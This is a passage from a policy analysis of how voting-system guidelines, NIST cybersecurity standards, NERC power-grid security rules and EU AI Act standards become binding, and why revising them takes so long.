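The EAC complied with the order but changed little. In May 2025 the commissioners unanimously adopted a policy in favour of paper records. Version 2.0 already required these in practice, because the only alternative it allowed was a form of cryptographic checking that no product on the market offered.

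In July, EAC staff presented a draft of version 2.1, which included clarifications and new data formats from NIST, as well as responses to the order. The EAC argued that version 2.0 already did what the order asked on barcodes. Only electronic machines can print the codes, and all of those must meet accessibility requirements, so the EAC considered them covered by the exception for disabilities. This reading would apparently let existing designs continue. The technical committee put off its vote on the draft and held working sessions until September. The advisory boards were still reviewing the draft in 2026. The EAC also began discussions about the old certificates, which it counted as action within the 180 days.

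The conflict that ended the commission was mainly about another part of the order, in which Trump sought to make people show documentary proof of citizenship when they registered to vote with the federal form. The EAC also maintains that form. A federal judge permanently blocked the requirement in October 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Election Assistance Commission*. Barrow (2026) writes in *Trump ousts election commission members in latest push to reshape U.S. voting* that the commission had resisted the President's efforts to impose it. One commissioner resigned in April 2026, and on 9 July the White House dismissed two others and allowed the last to resign. It said the President could remove people who were not "totally aligned" with the task of securing elections, and cited a Supreme Court decision from the month before on his power to remove members of another independent commission.

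Swasey (2026) reports that Matt Weil of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank that helped with the EAC's forecast, called the dismissals "unprecedented". The dismissals gave the White House more control over the EAC, but they also stopped the change to the guidelines that Trump had ordered and took away the White House's quickest way of changing them. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2026) said in August that nobody could adopt new or modified guidelines, or accredit a new laboratory, until it had commissioners again.

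Staff can still certify systems because the commissioners had already delegated that power to them. They can also withdraw certificates, but Just Security points out that they can't hear a manufacturer's appeal. This limit could matter if the White House pressed them to decertify machines it distrusted. Ben Hovland, one of the dismissed commissioners, and a colleague argue in the Center for American Progress' *Decertifying a Voting System Takes More Than a Presidential Declaration* (2026) that the EAC must follow the procedure in its own manual.

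Georgia's legislature had no more success when it tried to ban the codes directly. A 2024 law would have stopped the state from using QR codes for its official count from July 2026. Thanawala and Brumback (2026) report in *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* that lawmakers failed to find a replacement and, about a week before the deadline, postponed the change until 2028. Putting the technical rule in a statute didn't make new equipment available any sooner.

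### The case for the guidelines

The guidelines are voluntary but influential. Shanton notes that by 2020, 37 states and the District of Columbia had adopted some or all of the federal testing programme. Ben Adida, who runs VotingWorks, told Stella that the company could sell its system in very few states before certification and in "just about every state" after it. The EAC has certified 81 systems since 2009. Without a common programme, their makers might have had to repeat much of the basic testing for each state.

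Manufacturers still support systems certified to version 1.0 of the guidelines, and most of the election officials the EAC interviewed said their equipment worked well. Counties can also test machines on delivery, run a set of ballots with a known result before each election, and compare a sample of paper ballots with the machine's count afterwards. Such an audit, done well, can catch a miscount whichever version of the guidelines the machine meets.

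These checks help most with accuracy and do less for a blind voter whose machine is hard to use, or for a county whose old scanner is easier to attack. Accessibility and security are two of the main things version 2.0 improves, so much of the harm from the delay falls on people who would benefit from those changes.

### The review cycle

In 2022 the EAC adopted a regular review cycle for the guidelines. This was a sensible response to the 15-year gap between versions 1.0 and 2.0, because manufacturers should find small revisions easier to meet than another complete rewrite. Much of draft 2.1 is the kind of maintenance such a cycle should produce, including official interpretations that manufacturers would otherwise have to look up separately.

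The cycle has not yet produced a new edition. The draft appeared more than four years after version 2.0, and the commissioners had not adopted it a year later when they lost their jobs. A schedule can ensure that staff start a review on time, but finishing it requires three commissioners' votes. Certification could continue without the commissioners because they had delegated it to staff, but the adoption of guidelines stopped when they left because they had kept that power for themselves.

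More frequent editions would also cause trouble in the few states that approve only systems meeting the latest edition. If the EAC adopted version 2.1, a manufacturer that had just spent $1 million on certification to version 2.0 might have to get its system tested again before selling it in those states. The EAC could avoid this by letting existing certificates count for minor revisions, if state law allowed it.

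Barbara Simons, a long-serving member of the EAC's Board of Advisors, described the guidelines in October 2026 as "frozen in time until we have commissioners". The EAC forecasts that counties will replace about a sixth of their equipment by the 2028 presidential election. Unless the Senate confirms at least three new commissioners, version 2.0 will remain the newest edition of the guidelines that counties can ask for.

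## NIST's cybersecurity rules for agencies, contractors and companies

State laws gave force to the voluntary voting guidelines, and NIST's general cybersecurity advice also depends on other bodies' rules for its force. Federal agencies must follow it by law, contractors must follow part of it under their contracts, and most other companies can ignore it. Much of the technical content is the same for all three groups, so comparing them shows what legal force adds.

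| Who follows it | Main document | What makes it binding | First edition | Newest edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | SP 800-53 | A 2002 law and two FIPS | February 2005 | September 2020, with later updates |
| Contractors holding sensitive data | SP 800-171 | Contract clauses | June 2015 | May 2024 |
| Companies in general | Cybersecurity Framework | Nothing, unless a law or contract cites it | February 2014 | February 2024 |

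### How FISMA binds federal agencies

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA) required NIST to write security standards and guidelines for all federal systems except national security systems. Congress replaced the Act in 2014 but kept this arrangement. The main guideline, SP 800-53, is a catalogue of more than a thousand controls, which are safeguards such as locking an account after several failed logins.

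As a guideline, SP 800-53 has no force of its own. It becomes binding in steps:

1. FIPS 199, from 2004, requires an agency to rate each system low, moderate or high, according to the harm a breach could do.
2. FIPS 200, from 2006, requires the agency to start from the matching set of controls in NIST's catalogue, called a baseline.
3. The agency fills in details that NIST leaves open, such as how often to scan for flaws, and a senior official accepts the remaining risk.
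4. The agency's inspector general reviews its security every year, and OMB oversees the whole system.

FIPS 200 doesn't name a fixed edition of SP 800-53, so NIST can change what agencies must do by publishing a new one. Agencies normally get a year to update existing systems.

NIST revised the catalogue in December 2006, December 2007, August 2009, April 2013 and September 2020. More than seven years passed between the last two revisions, and Sheppard Mullin's *NIST Issues Long-Awaited Final Guidance on Security and Privacy Controls* notes that the 2020 revision had spent many years in draft.

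Smaller updates can be much faster. An executive order of June 2025 gave NIST until 2 September to improve its advice on software patches, and NIST finished on 27 August. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* states that the baselines did not change, so agencies got new controls to choose from but no new minimum requirements. Biometric Update's *NIST revision of SP 800-53 highlights rising stakes in patch, update security* nevertheless called the update a major revision.

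Critics whom Choi cites say that FISMA became a paperwork exercise with lax enforcement, and that reported security incidents rose by more than 1,120% between 2006 and 2014. The increase is weak evidence against FISMA, because attacks were increasing everywhere and agencies that monitor their networks better also report more incidents. The complaint about paperwork is more serious, because an auditor can easily check that an agency has documented a control but can't easily tell whether it would stop an attacker.

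### The password advice

Regular revision doesn't guarantee that NIST will correct a mistake. In 2003 Bill Burr, a NIST manager, drafted advice on passwords for another guideline, SP 800-63, which NIST published in 2004. The advice encouraged organisations to require passwords with a mixture of capital letters, numbers and symbols. Many organisations also made people change their passwords every few months.

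Burr had little data on the passwords people chose, so the guideline used a formula to estimate their strength. The first character counted for 4 bits, each of the next seven for 2 bits, and each of the next twelve for 1.5 bits. A rule requiring capitals and non-letters added 6 bits. "Password1!" has ten characters, so it scores 4 + 14 + 3 + 6 = 27 bits, as if an attacker had to search about 134 million equally likely passwords. But an attacker would try it almost at once, because people tend to meet such rules by putting a capital at the start and a number and symbol at the end.

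Better data became available in December 2009, when a hacker stole 32 million passwords from the games company RockYou. Within a year, researchers used leaked passwords to show that the formula was a poor guide to real attacks. Another team found that someone who knew a person's old password could often work out the new one in seconds.

NIST issued new editions of the guideline in 2011 and 2013 but kept the formula. In June 2017 it advised organisations to drop rules requiring a mix of character types, to stop requiring routine password changes, and to reject passwords that appear on lists of common or stolen ones. The correction came 13 years after the guideline was first published and about seven years after good evidence against the advice appeared. By then many organisations had copied the old rules into their own policies, where NIST could not change them. NIST had also put a complexity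 rule into its requirements for contractors, and defence companies still have to follow it.

### An old edition in defence contracts

Contractors often hold government data that is sensitive but not secret, such as personal records or technical data under export controls. NIST wrote SP 800-171 to protect this data on contractors' own computers. A federal regulation requires agencies to use it, and the Defense Department originally gave its contractors until December 2017 to comply, according to the Federal Register (2024).

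The Defense Department's contract clause used to require whichever edition of SP 800-171 was current when the department invited bids. Revision 3, which NIST was about to publish in spring 2024, would therefore have applied to new contracts immediately. On 2 May the department told its contracting officers to require Revision 2 instead, as Crowell & Moring reported in *"Miss Me with Rev. 3," Says DoD* (2024). NIST published Revision 3 on 14 May.

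There were good reasons for the freeze. Lockheed Martin welcomed it in *Cyber DFARS, NIST SP 800-171 DOD Class Deviation* (2024), calling the change of edition "a significant undertaking for the industry". Clark Hill's *DOD Issues Class Deviation Regarding Cyber Security Requirements* adds that the department needed time to prepare its own supporting systems. Without the freeze, a company that bid for one contract in April and another in June could have had to meet two editions at once.

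The May order was temporary, and the department could rescind it at any time. But in October 2024 the department made the freeze harder to undo by also writing Revision 2 into the regulation for its new Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme for checking contractors' compliance. If it rescinded only the May order, contractors would have to meet Revision 3 while assessors tested them against Revision 2. Holland & Knight (2024) reported that the department would need further rulemaking to adopt Revision 3.

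| Date | Event | Age of Revision 2 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | NIST publishes Revision 2 | 0 |
| December 2023 | The department proposes the certification programme | 3 years 10 months |
| May 2024 | The department fixes Revision 2 in contracts, and NIST publishes Revision 3 | 4 years 3 months |
| October 2024 | The department issues the final certification rule, using Revision 2 | 4 years 8 months |
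| November 2025 | New contracts start to require self-assessments under the programme | 5 years 9 months |
| July 2026 | The department says it will move to Revision 3 but gives no date | 6 years 5 months |
| December 2026 | Revision 2 still applies | 6 years 10 months |

The department took almost ten months to turn its proposed certification rule into a final one. If it proposed a rule adopting Revision 3 in January 2027 and worked at the same pace, it would finish around November 2027, when Revision 3 would be three and a half years old. Contractors would then need time to comply. NIST took four years and three months to replace Revision 2. If it took as long to replace Revision 3, it would publish Revision 4 in August 2028, and defence contractors could be one edition behind again within a year of catching up.

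The delay affects what contractors have to do. Revision 3 adds requirements on supplier security and, according to Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026), on matters such as software inventories. It also requires contractors to check new passwords against a list of common and compromised ones. Revision 2 only requires them to enforce "a minimum password complexity", which NIST had advised against in 2017, nearly three years before it published that revision.

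The certification programme also lags behind NIST on SP 800-172, a set of extra protections for the most sensitive programmes. *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* counts 80 new controls in NIST's latest edition, but the certification programme still uses 24 controls from the February 2021 version.

Civilian agencies started much later. President Obama ordered common rules for this kind of data in 2010, but the government did not propose a standard contract clause until January 2025. That proposal cited Revision 2, which was already out of date. A new proposal in June 2026 cites Revision 3, according to National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026). Cozen O'Connor's *Start Spreading the News* (2026) notes that when a regulation names an edition, contractors do not have to track NIST's updates until the regulation is revised. The defence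 example shows how long that can take. If the civilian rule takes effect before the defence rule is revised, a company that works for both kinds of agency will have to follow two editions.

### Who checks the contractors

Defence contractors mostly grade their own cybersecurity, and some have scored themselves too highly. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) describes how Logzone gave itself a nearly perfect score. A government audit found the score badly wrong, and the company paid about $500,000 to settle the case.

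The certification programme would have made independent assessments a general requirement from 10 November 2026. On 13 July the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended that phase, saying that high costs and a shortage of assessors were driving small businesses away from defence work. In September it ordered officials to remove the independent assessments from contracts, which will make the decision harder to reverse. A task force had proposed some short- and medium-term changes by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

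The Department of War still makes some checks of its own, but nearly nine years after the original deadline it relies mainly on contractors' own reports. Its *About CMMC* confirms that the self-assessments remain compulsory. As with voting-machine certification, officials could write the requirement much faster than they could find enough qualified people to test compliance.

### Why the Cybersecurity Framework was fast

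Most private companies have no such contract, though some industries, including electricity, have mandatory security rules. For the rest, President Obama ordered NIST in February 2013 to write a voluntary framework, aimed first at critical infrastructure. NIST published it a year later. The Cybersecurity Enhancement Act gave this work a basis in statute in December 2014. NIST made small changes to the framework in April 2018 and larger ones in February 2024.

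NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a planning method. It originally divided security into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), and the 2024 edition added a sixth, govern. A company describes its current practices in a Current Profile and its goals in a Target Profile, then works to close the gap between them. The company itself decides which of the framework's many specific outcomes to include in its target.

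Under the 2018 edition of NIST's framework, a company should either fix newly discovered flaws or document them as accepted risks. For details, NIST referred readers to SP 800-53, which called for fixing flaws within "organization-defined response times". A company could therefore allow itself two days or a year and still say it was following the framework.

This freedom is a large part of why NIST finished so quickly. It did not need to agree on a minimum level of security, so companies had less reason to fight over the text. It could also reuse its earlier work for agencies under FISMA, and the President had ordered it to draw on existing industry standards. NIST also had a firm deadline, although deadlines alone have not made it fast elsewhere. For example, it missed its own target for clearing the backlog in the flaw database.

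After NIST published the framework, nobody had to build tests or accredit laboratories, as the EAC had to for voting machines. A company could claim to use the framework on the day it came out, so there is no equivalent of a first conforming product. NIST wasn't especially fast at revising it. The second edition came four years and two months after the first, and the third came five years and ten months after that.

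### What is known about the effects

Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis, whom Choi cites, found in 2023 that the framework was the dominant cybersecurity framework among small and medium-sized businesses. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in February 2022 that the responsible agencies had determined the extent of its adoption in only three of 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

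No good study shows that companies using the framework suffer fewer breaches. Such a study would be difficult because companies that adopt it probably differ from others in ways such as how much they spend on security. Large companies also attract more attacks, and many breaches never become public. Because the framework is flexible, a researcher would also have to decide what counts as using it, and NIST has never set a threshold. Melanie Teplinsky, a cybersecurity lawyer, argued in 2023 that voluntary compliance had largely failed to produce effective security. That may be true, but the same lack of data makes it hard to prove.

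The Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of December 2020 is binding, but it has had problems too. It covers connected devices, such as cameras and building sensors, that federal agencies buy. The act required NIST to write guidelines for these devices and, from December 2022, barred agencies from buying devices that would prevent the agencies from following the guidelines. An agency could waive the ban in some cases, through a process that OMB was supposed to establish.

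NIST published its main guideline in November 2021, a year before the ban began. GAO found that OMB still had no waiver process when the ban was about to take effect. Two years later, GAO was still urging several agencies to finish listing the devices they owned. Without a full list, an agency can't know which of its devices fall short. As with post-quantum encryption, the time NIST took to write its guidance was not the main cause of delay.

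### Choi's argument against the frameworks

Choi first published the case against NIST's software frameworks in March 2024 and developed it further in 2025. Choi argues that the frameworks help an organisation govern itself but aren't standards in the ordinary sense, because they don't make practice more uniform. In most cases, adopting one only means writing down a justification for what the organisation already does. Choi makes the same criticism of NIST's guidance on secure software development and its AI Risk Management Framework.

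NIST may have kept its standards vague to protect innovation, or to get companies involved before gradually raising its demands. Choi finds both explanations plausible but incomplete, because NIST has studied software standards for more than half a century and has not used its revisions to add objective measures. Industry pressure is another possible explanation, but the law lets NIST write its own standards when private ones are inadequate, and its software standards were already vague in the 1980s, when the agency had more influence.

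Choi's own explanation comes from that earlier period, when NIST tried to standardise how people documented and tested software of every kind. Projects varied too much, and for testing NIST ended up recommending little more than that each vendor write its own plan. Experts still disagree about whether careful step-by-step development is safer than faster methods with frequent changes, and nobody can measure the results well enough to settle the question. If Choi is right, another agency would fail for the same reason. NIST has succeeded mainly with narrow tasks. By Choi's count in March 2024, it had issued only seven new FIPS since 1995 and none since 2015. The three it published that August were all for encryption.

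Companies may use the framework because it is flexible. A hospital, a bank and a ten-person software firm face different threats and can afford different defences, so a fixed list of requirements would be too weak for some and too expensive for others. The defence programme partly supports this explanation. Its requirements are much more specific, and the department itself concluded that the costs were driving away small firms. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that universities with defence research contracts also want more flexibility. However, part of the cost came from independent assessments and a shortage of assessors rather than from the requirements themselves.

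The defence rules weaken Choi's argument in another way. Revision 2 of SP 800-171 has 110 requirements, and an auditor can check whether a company meets them, which is how the government could show that Logzone's score was wrong. It would be much harder to bring a similar case against a company that exaggerated its use of the Cybersecurity Framework, because the company chooses its own target. NIST can therefore write security requirements that outsiders can check. But it has not shown how much meeting them reduces the risk of a breach, and on this point Choi's criticism holds for the contractors' rules too.

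Flexible guidance can also become testable if a regulator sets the missing requirements. NIST lets each organisation decide how quickly to fix a flaw, but CISA gives civilian agencies two weeks when attackers are already using the flaw. Revision 3 of SP 800-171 leaves dozens of values open, and the Defense Department published its choices for them in April 2025. This arrangement suits NIST, which has technical expertise but no authority to decide how much security others should pay for.

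Choi is therefore right that the framework is a poor legal test on its own, though it may be a useful planning tool. Ohio gives companies that follow the framework a defence against data-breach lawsuits, but lets them decide the details the framework leaves open. The legislature could have required companies to fix known, actively exploited flaws within a set number of days to qualify for the defence. It would then have had to choose the number, or name a regulator to set and update it.

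## Smart-grid and power-grid security standards

For electricity, Congress has twice paired a standards body with a regulator that can make its standards binding. Under the Energy Policy Act of 2005, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts rules for the high-voltage grid, and companies must follow them once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. In the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007, Congress told NIST to coordinate smart-grid standards and FERC to adopt them. FERC approved NERC's first cybersecurity rules in 2008, but it declined to adopt the first smart-grid standards NIST sent.

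### The smart-grid mandate

A smart grid adds communications to the electricity network, so that a meter can report how much power a home uses each hour or a utility can signal an air conditioner to run less. The equipment comes from hundreds of suppliers and has to exchange data in a common form.

Congress gave NIST "primary responsibility" for coordinating the necessary standards. Under the US Code's *Smart grid interoperability framework* (2015), NIST had to start within 60 days and report on its progress within a year, but the standards had no deadline. Congress authorised $5 million a year for five years. Once FERC judged that NIST's work had led to "sufficient consensus", which the law did not define, it had to begin a rulemaking to adopt whatever standards were necessary.

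In 2009 NIST held three public workshops with more than 1,500 participants, then set up a Smart Grid Interoperability Panel. *Smart Regulation and Federalism for the Smart Grid* (Eisen, 2013) describes a panel of nearly 2,000 members from more than 780 organisations. The panel identified useful existing standards, looked for gaps and asked private standards bodies to fill them, rather than writing standards itself.

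NIST published its first framework in January 2010, listing 75 existing standards. That October, almost three years after the mandate, it sent FERC five families of standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Four covered data formats for utility equipment and the fifth covered cybersecurity, according to Urgent Communications' *NIST releases smart-grid interoperability standards*. FERC thought several hundred more might follow.

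### Why FERC declined

On 19 July 2011 FERC found "insufficient consensus" to adopt the standards and closed the case. POWER Magazine's *FERC Declines Rulemaking, Tosses Smart Grid Interoperability Standards Back to NIST* quotes its reasons. Almost all commenters had opposed adoption, citing weak cybersecurity and the risk that adopting individual standards too early would have unintended consequences. FERC also noted that NIST had chosen the five families of standards before all of its selection procedures were in place.

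The standards themselves were not especially controversial. George Arnold, who led NIST's smart-grid work, pointed out that large utilities already used them. Most opponents objected to making them compulsory. State regulators, who approve local utility projects, feared that FERC would take over some of that power. Utilities argued that a mandate would lock them into technology that might become obsolete.

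Utilities, which would pay for much of the equipment, also complained that they had too few votes on NIST's panel. They made up about 10% of its members, and a standard needed 75% support, so it could pass even if every utility opposed it. Utilities wanted a rule that also required support from each part of the industry. The North American Energy Standards Board (NAESB), a private body, has such a rule, which requires 67% support overall and 40% within each segment. Under that rule, utilities could have blocked a standard if they formed their own segment.

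Adoption might not have changed much anyway. Route Fifty's *FERC lacks the juice to enforce smart grid security, study finds* (2011) reported that Congress's auditors found the 2007 Act had given FERC no specific power to enforce the standards.

### Use without adoption

Eisen argues that FERC made the right choice because technical standards gain acceptance through use, and FERC could still step in later. The best evidence is Green Button, a scheme that lets customers download their electricity data. In 2010 NIST's panel asked NAESB to create a common format for this data, and NAESB finished it that December. A second standard, for sending the data to companies that customers choose, followed a year later. The White House announced Green Button in January 2012, and California's three large investor-owned utilities built their websites on the new standards.

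That was fast, but the law played a part. California and Texas already required utilities to give customers electronic access to their data, and the standard helped utilities comply.

Manufacturers also used the standards without a federal mandate. NEMA (2011), the trade association for makers of electrical equipment, welcomed FERC's decision and reported that a number of its members already made products to standards in NIST's catalogue. FERC's regulations now list some of NAESB's smart-grid standards as voluntary guidance. In October 2025 FERC tried to give that guidance an expiry date, but it withdrew the change in December after an objection, as FERC's *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled “Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting”* (2025) explains.

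Companies have a commercial reason to follow compatibility standards, since a meter that can't exchange data with other equipment is hard to sell. They have less incentive to follow security standards, because a utility pays for its own defences but a failure on its part of the grid can cut off other companies' customers.

### How a grid rule becomes binding

The industry founded NERC in 1968, and for decades its rules were voluntary. In August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had broken several of those rules. The 2005 Act changed compliance from a "voluntary, peer-driven undertaking to a mandatory function", in the words of the Congressional Research Service's *The Smart Grid and Cybersecurity*. FERC certified NERC as the official drafting body in 2006. A new rule now goes through these steps:

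1. FERC, NERC or an outside party proposes a subject.
2. A drafting team, mostly volunteers from the industry, writes the text.
3. NERC publishes the text for comment, and voters who have joined the pool for that project cast their ballots.
4. The text passes if at least 75% of the pool takes part and two-thirds of the weighted vote is in favour. Otherwise the team revises it and tries again.
5. After a final ballot, NERC's independent board adopts the rule and files it with FERC.
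6. FERC invites comments on most major rules, then approves the rule or sends it back.
7. Companies get a fixed period to comply, often two years or more.

FERC can order NERC to write a rule on a particular subject but can't amend the text. In practice it often approves a flawed rule and orders NERC to improve it, because sending it back would leave an older rule, or no rule, in force.

NERC sorts its voters into ten segments, each with equal weight if it has enough voters. Six consist mainly of companies and grid operators that must follow the rules. The other four represent large and small electricity users, governments and regional reliability bodies. Even if those four had full weight and unanimously supported a proposed rule, it would still need about 45% support in the other six. The industry can therefore block a rule, which utilities could not do on NIST's panel.

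NERC's board can override a failed ballot in some circumstances. When a rule on preparing power plants for cold weather kept failing ballots, the board's chair warned that the board might have to act itself, according to RTO Insider's *CIP-012-1*.

### From version 1 to version 5

NERC filed its first set of cybersecurity rules, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, in August 2006, and FERC approved them in January 2008. Companies had to comply in stages, ending in 2010. The standards cover matters such as staff training, network access and recovery after an attack.

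Version 1 had a serious weakness because it let each company decide which of its assets were critical, and most of the requirements applied only to computers that those assets depended on. In April 2009 NERC's security chief, Michael Assante, reported that only 29% of companies that owned or ran power plants had identified at least one critical asset, compared with about 63% of transmission line owners. Some small plants were unimportant on their own, but companies also had an incentive to find nothing critical.

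Version 5, which FERC approved in November 2013, replaced this judgement with fixed criteria that companies must now use to rate their systems as high, medium or low impact. A control centre that runs at least 1,500 megawatts of generation, for example, can't be rated low. Version 5 became enforceable in July 2016, eight and a half years after FERC approved version 1. FERC had approved version 4 in 2012, but version 5 replaced it before it took effect.

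### The newest rules

The table compares several rules, including some that FERC approved in 2025 and 2026.

| Rule | FERC's order or first inquiry | NERC files | FERC approves | Companies must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP version 5 | January 2008 | January 2013 | November 2013 | July 2016 |
| Physical security | March 2014 | May 2014 | November 2014 | From October 2015 |
| Virtual machines | February 2020 | July 2024 | March 2026 | 2028 |
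| Monitoring inside networks | January 2023 | June 2024 | June 2025 | October 2028 to October 2030 |

The rule on virtual machines shows how far the CIP standards had fallen behind. A virtual machine is a software copy of a computer, and one physical server can run many of them. Ordinary data centres adopted virtual machines in the 2000s, but the standards still largely assumed separate physical devices behind a fixed boundary (Morgan Lewis, *Virtualization in the CIP Environment*, 2026). In *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), FERC approved 11 revised standards that accommodate virtual machines. Companies don't have to use virtual machines, and those that want to can adopt the revised standards early.

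The monitoring rule deals with attackers who have already got past a network's outer defences. FERC asked NERC to extend it to more systems, such as those that control access to buildings and networks, and approved the extension on 10 August 2026. Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* (2026) puts the last deadline at October 2031, almost nine years after FERC first ordered the work.

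FERC also tightened the rules for low-impact systems in March 2026. Most grid computer systems have this rating, and an attacker who reached many of them at once could do much more damage than the rating suggests. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) requires companies to authenticate remote users, protect their passwords in transit and detect malicious traffic. FERC had last approved an edition in March 2023, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023). It approved an intermediate edition, CIP-003-10, on the same day as CIP-003-11, because NERC had started the newer edition before FERC finished reviewing the older one.

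### Who shaped the rules

The clearest evidence of industry influence is a series of exceptions that NERC included in its drafts and FERC then restricted. Version 1 let companies apply "reasonable business judgment" and accept some risks instead of meeting a requirement. FERC ordered NERC to remove this language. Under 17 requirements in version 5, companies had to "identify, assess, and correct" their own failures. FERC considered the phrase too vague to enforce, and NERC removed it before version 5 took effect.

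A similar dispute arose over the 2026 standards. Some old grid equipment can't meet every requirement. A controller might be unable to record failed logins, for example, and replacing it early could be expensive. Since 2008, a company with such equipment has had to apply for an exception, justify it and protect the equipment in another way. NERC proposed to let companies decide for themselves when a system couldn't meet a requirement, provided they documented the decision and defended it if auditors asked. NERC argued that applications had become much less common and that the process was a burden.

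FERC worried that nobody would know how often companies used the new exception. It approved the standards but ordered NERC to write criteria for the exception, make companies report each use, and send FERC combined figures every year. It did not restore the requirement for advance approval. This was a reasonable compromise, since old equipment is a real problem. Reporting should reveal widespread abuse, though only after it has happened.

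Few outsiders take part at this stage. Seven organisations commented on the virtual-machine standards, and none was a consumer group. On the low-impact rule, FERC heard from NERC, a group of six trade associations and two private individuals. The individuals wanted companies to have to detect intrusions and respond to them within set times. FERC declined to add the response times, noting that companies already needed response plans and that NERC was working on further guidance.

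Some of the biggest gaps in the federal security rules exist because the 2005 Act excludes local distribution. Many smart-grid devices, including household meters, connect to that part of the network, so the rules don't cover them. State regulators can set their own requirements.

### Audits, penalties and incidents

Because the rules are binding, auditors can check whether companies follow them. FERC's staff reported in October 2025 that most of the security processes it had examined met the requirements, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025). The following year's result was similar. Both reports summarize confidential audits of a few companies, so they can't show how well the whole industry complies.

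The audits have also found companies that the rules had missed. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026) describes an owner that ran new generating equipment, of the kind used in solar and wind farms, commercially for more than a year before registering with NERC. In other cases, one control point ran equipment for several operators, each of which had rated its own systems low impact. If three operators each had 600 megawatts, each would be below the 1,500-megawatt threshold, but a hacker who took over the shared control point could affect 1,800 megawatts.

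Penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations by an unnamed company, which news reports identified as Duke Energy. A penalty of that size is a much stronger incentive than anything in the voluntary Cybersecurity Framework.

It is harder to tell whether the rules have prevented attacks. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, and no comparable cyberattack on the US grid became public in the following decade. The rules may have helped, but so may US operators' other defences or foreign governments' fear of retaliation. Physical attacks have succeeded, including one in December 2022, when gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers.

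### What binding force gained and what it cost

Making the standards mandatory brought audits, penalties and fixed criteria for deciding which systems need protection. It also gave FERC a way to correct weak drafts. The cost per company can be modest. According to PolicyRisk's *FERC Bolsters Cyber Defenses for Low-Impact Power Grids*, FERC estimated that the new low-impact rule would cost about $8.3 million a year across 1,673 organisations, or roughly $5,000 each. That estimate covers mainly paperwork and leaves out much of the cost of new equipment.

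The rules have been slow to change, but the approve-or-send-back design doesn't always cause long delays. After gunmen damaged a California substation in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a physical-security standard, and NERC finished in 11 weeks. Revising it took much longer. FERC asked NERC to review the standard after the Moore County attack but set no deadline for a new text. FERC approved the revision in September 2026, almost four years after the attack, with compliance due in October 2028, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026).

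NERC also moved quickly on data centres, which can destabilise the grid if many disconnect at once. FERC ordered mandatory standards for them in July 2026 (Patel 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). By mid-October the proposed standards had passed their final ballot but still needed approval from NERC's board and FERC. They would apply to computing sites of at least 50 megawatts with a high-voltage connection (Walton 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC had been studying the problem since 2024, so the work took longer than the three months between the order and the ballot.

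NERC itself decided that its normal process was too slow. In 2025 its board set up a task force, partly because of "historical challenges keeping up with cybersecurity and technology" (Henry, *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force*). NERC's *White Paper One page Summary* (2025) lists several options, including hiring outsiders to draft standards and replacing ballots with public comments. Ending the ballots would remove the industry's veto, but it might make it harder for NERC to learn which requirements companies could not meet. The board accepted the task force's final recommendations in February 2026. They include setting priorities for new standards twice a year (Mitchell, *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*).

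Faster drafting would shorten only part of the delay. For the network-monitoring rule, NERC took 17 months to write and ballot the text, FERC took 12 months to approve it, and the first companies then had 39 months to comply. If NERC had worked twice as fast, those companies' deadline would have been early 2028 instead of October 2028. Halving the compliance period would have moved the deadline to early 2027, but companies would have had much less time to install monitoring equipment without disrupting the systems that run the grid.

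## European standards for the AI Act

American power companies must follow a security standard once a regulator approves it, whereas the EU's AI Act imposes duties directly and lets companies use European standards to show they have met them. CEN-CENELEC was supposed to finish these standards by April 2025. By October 2026 only one was ready for companies to rely on, and the EU had postponed the duties by up to 16 months.

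### What the Act leaves to the committee

Most of the standards concern "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

The Act describes the requirements for these systems in general terms. For example, training data must be "sufficiently representative" and a system must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy. The standards are meant to tell a company that sells software for ranking job applicants what those phrases mean for its product and how to measure whether the product meets them.

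The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ten areas in which the Commission requested standards: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The work went to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC had set up in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act.

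### What a company loses without a standard

A company that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, so a regulator that thinks the company's system breaks the rules has to prove it. Without a standard, the company must devise its own way to comply and be ready to defend it, which Smith, a specialist in AI standards, describes as more complex and costly.

Without a harmonised standard, makers of most stand-alone systems still assess their own compliance, so they mainly lose certainty. Makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, can assess their own compliance only if they follow harmonised standards. Otherwise, they must hire a notified body, a private organisation that a government has authorised to check products.

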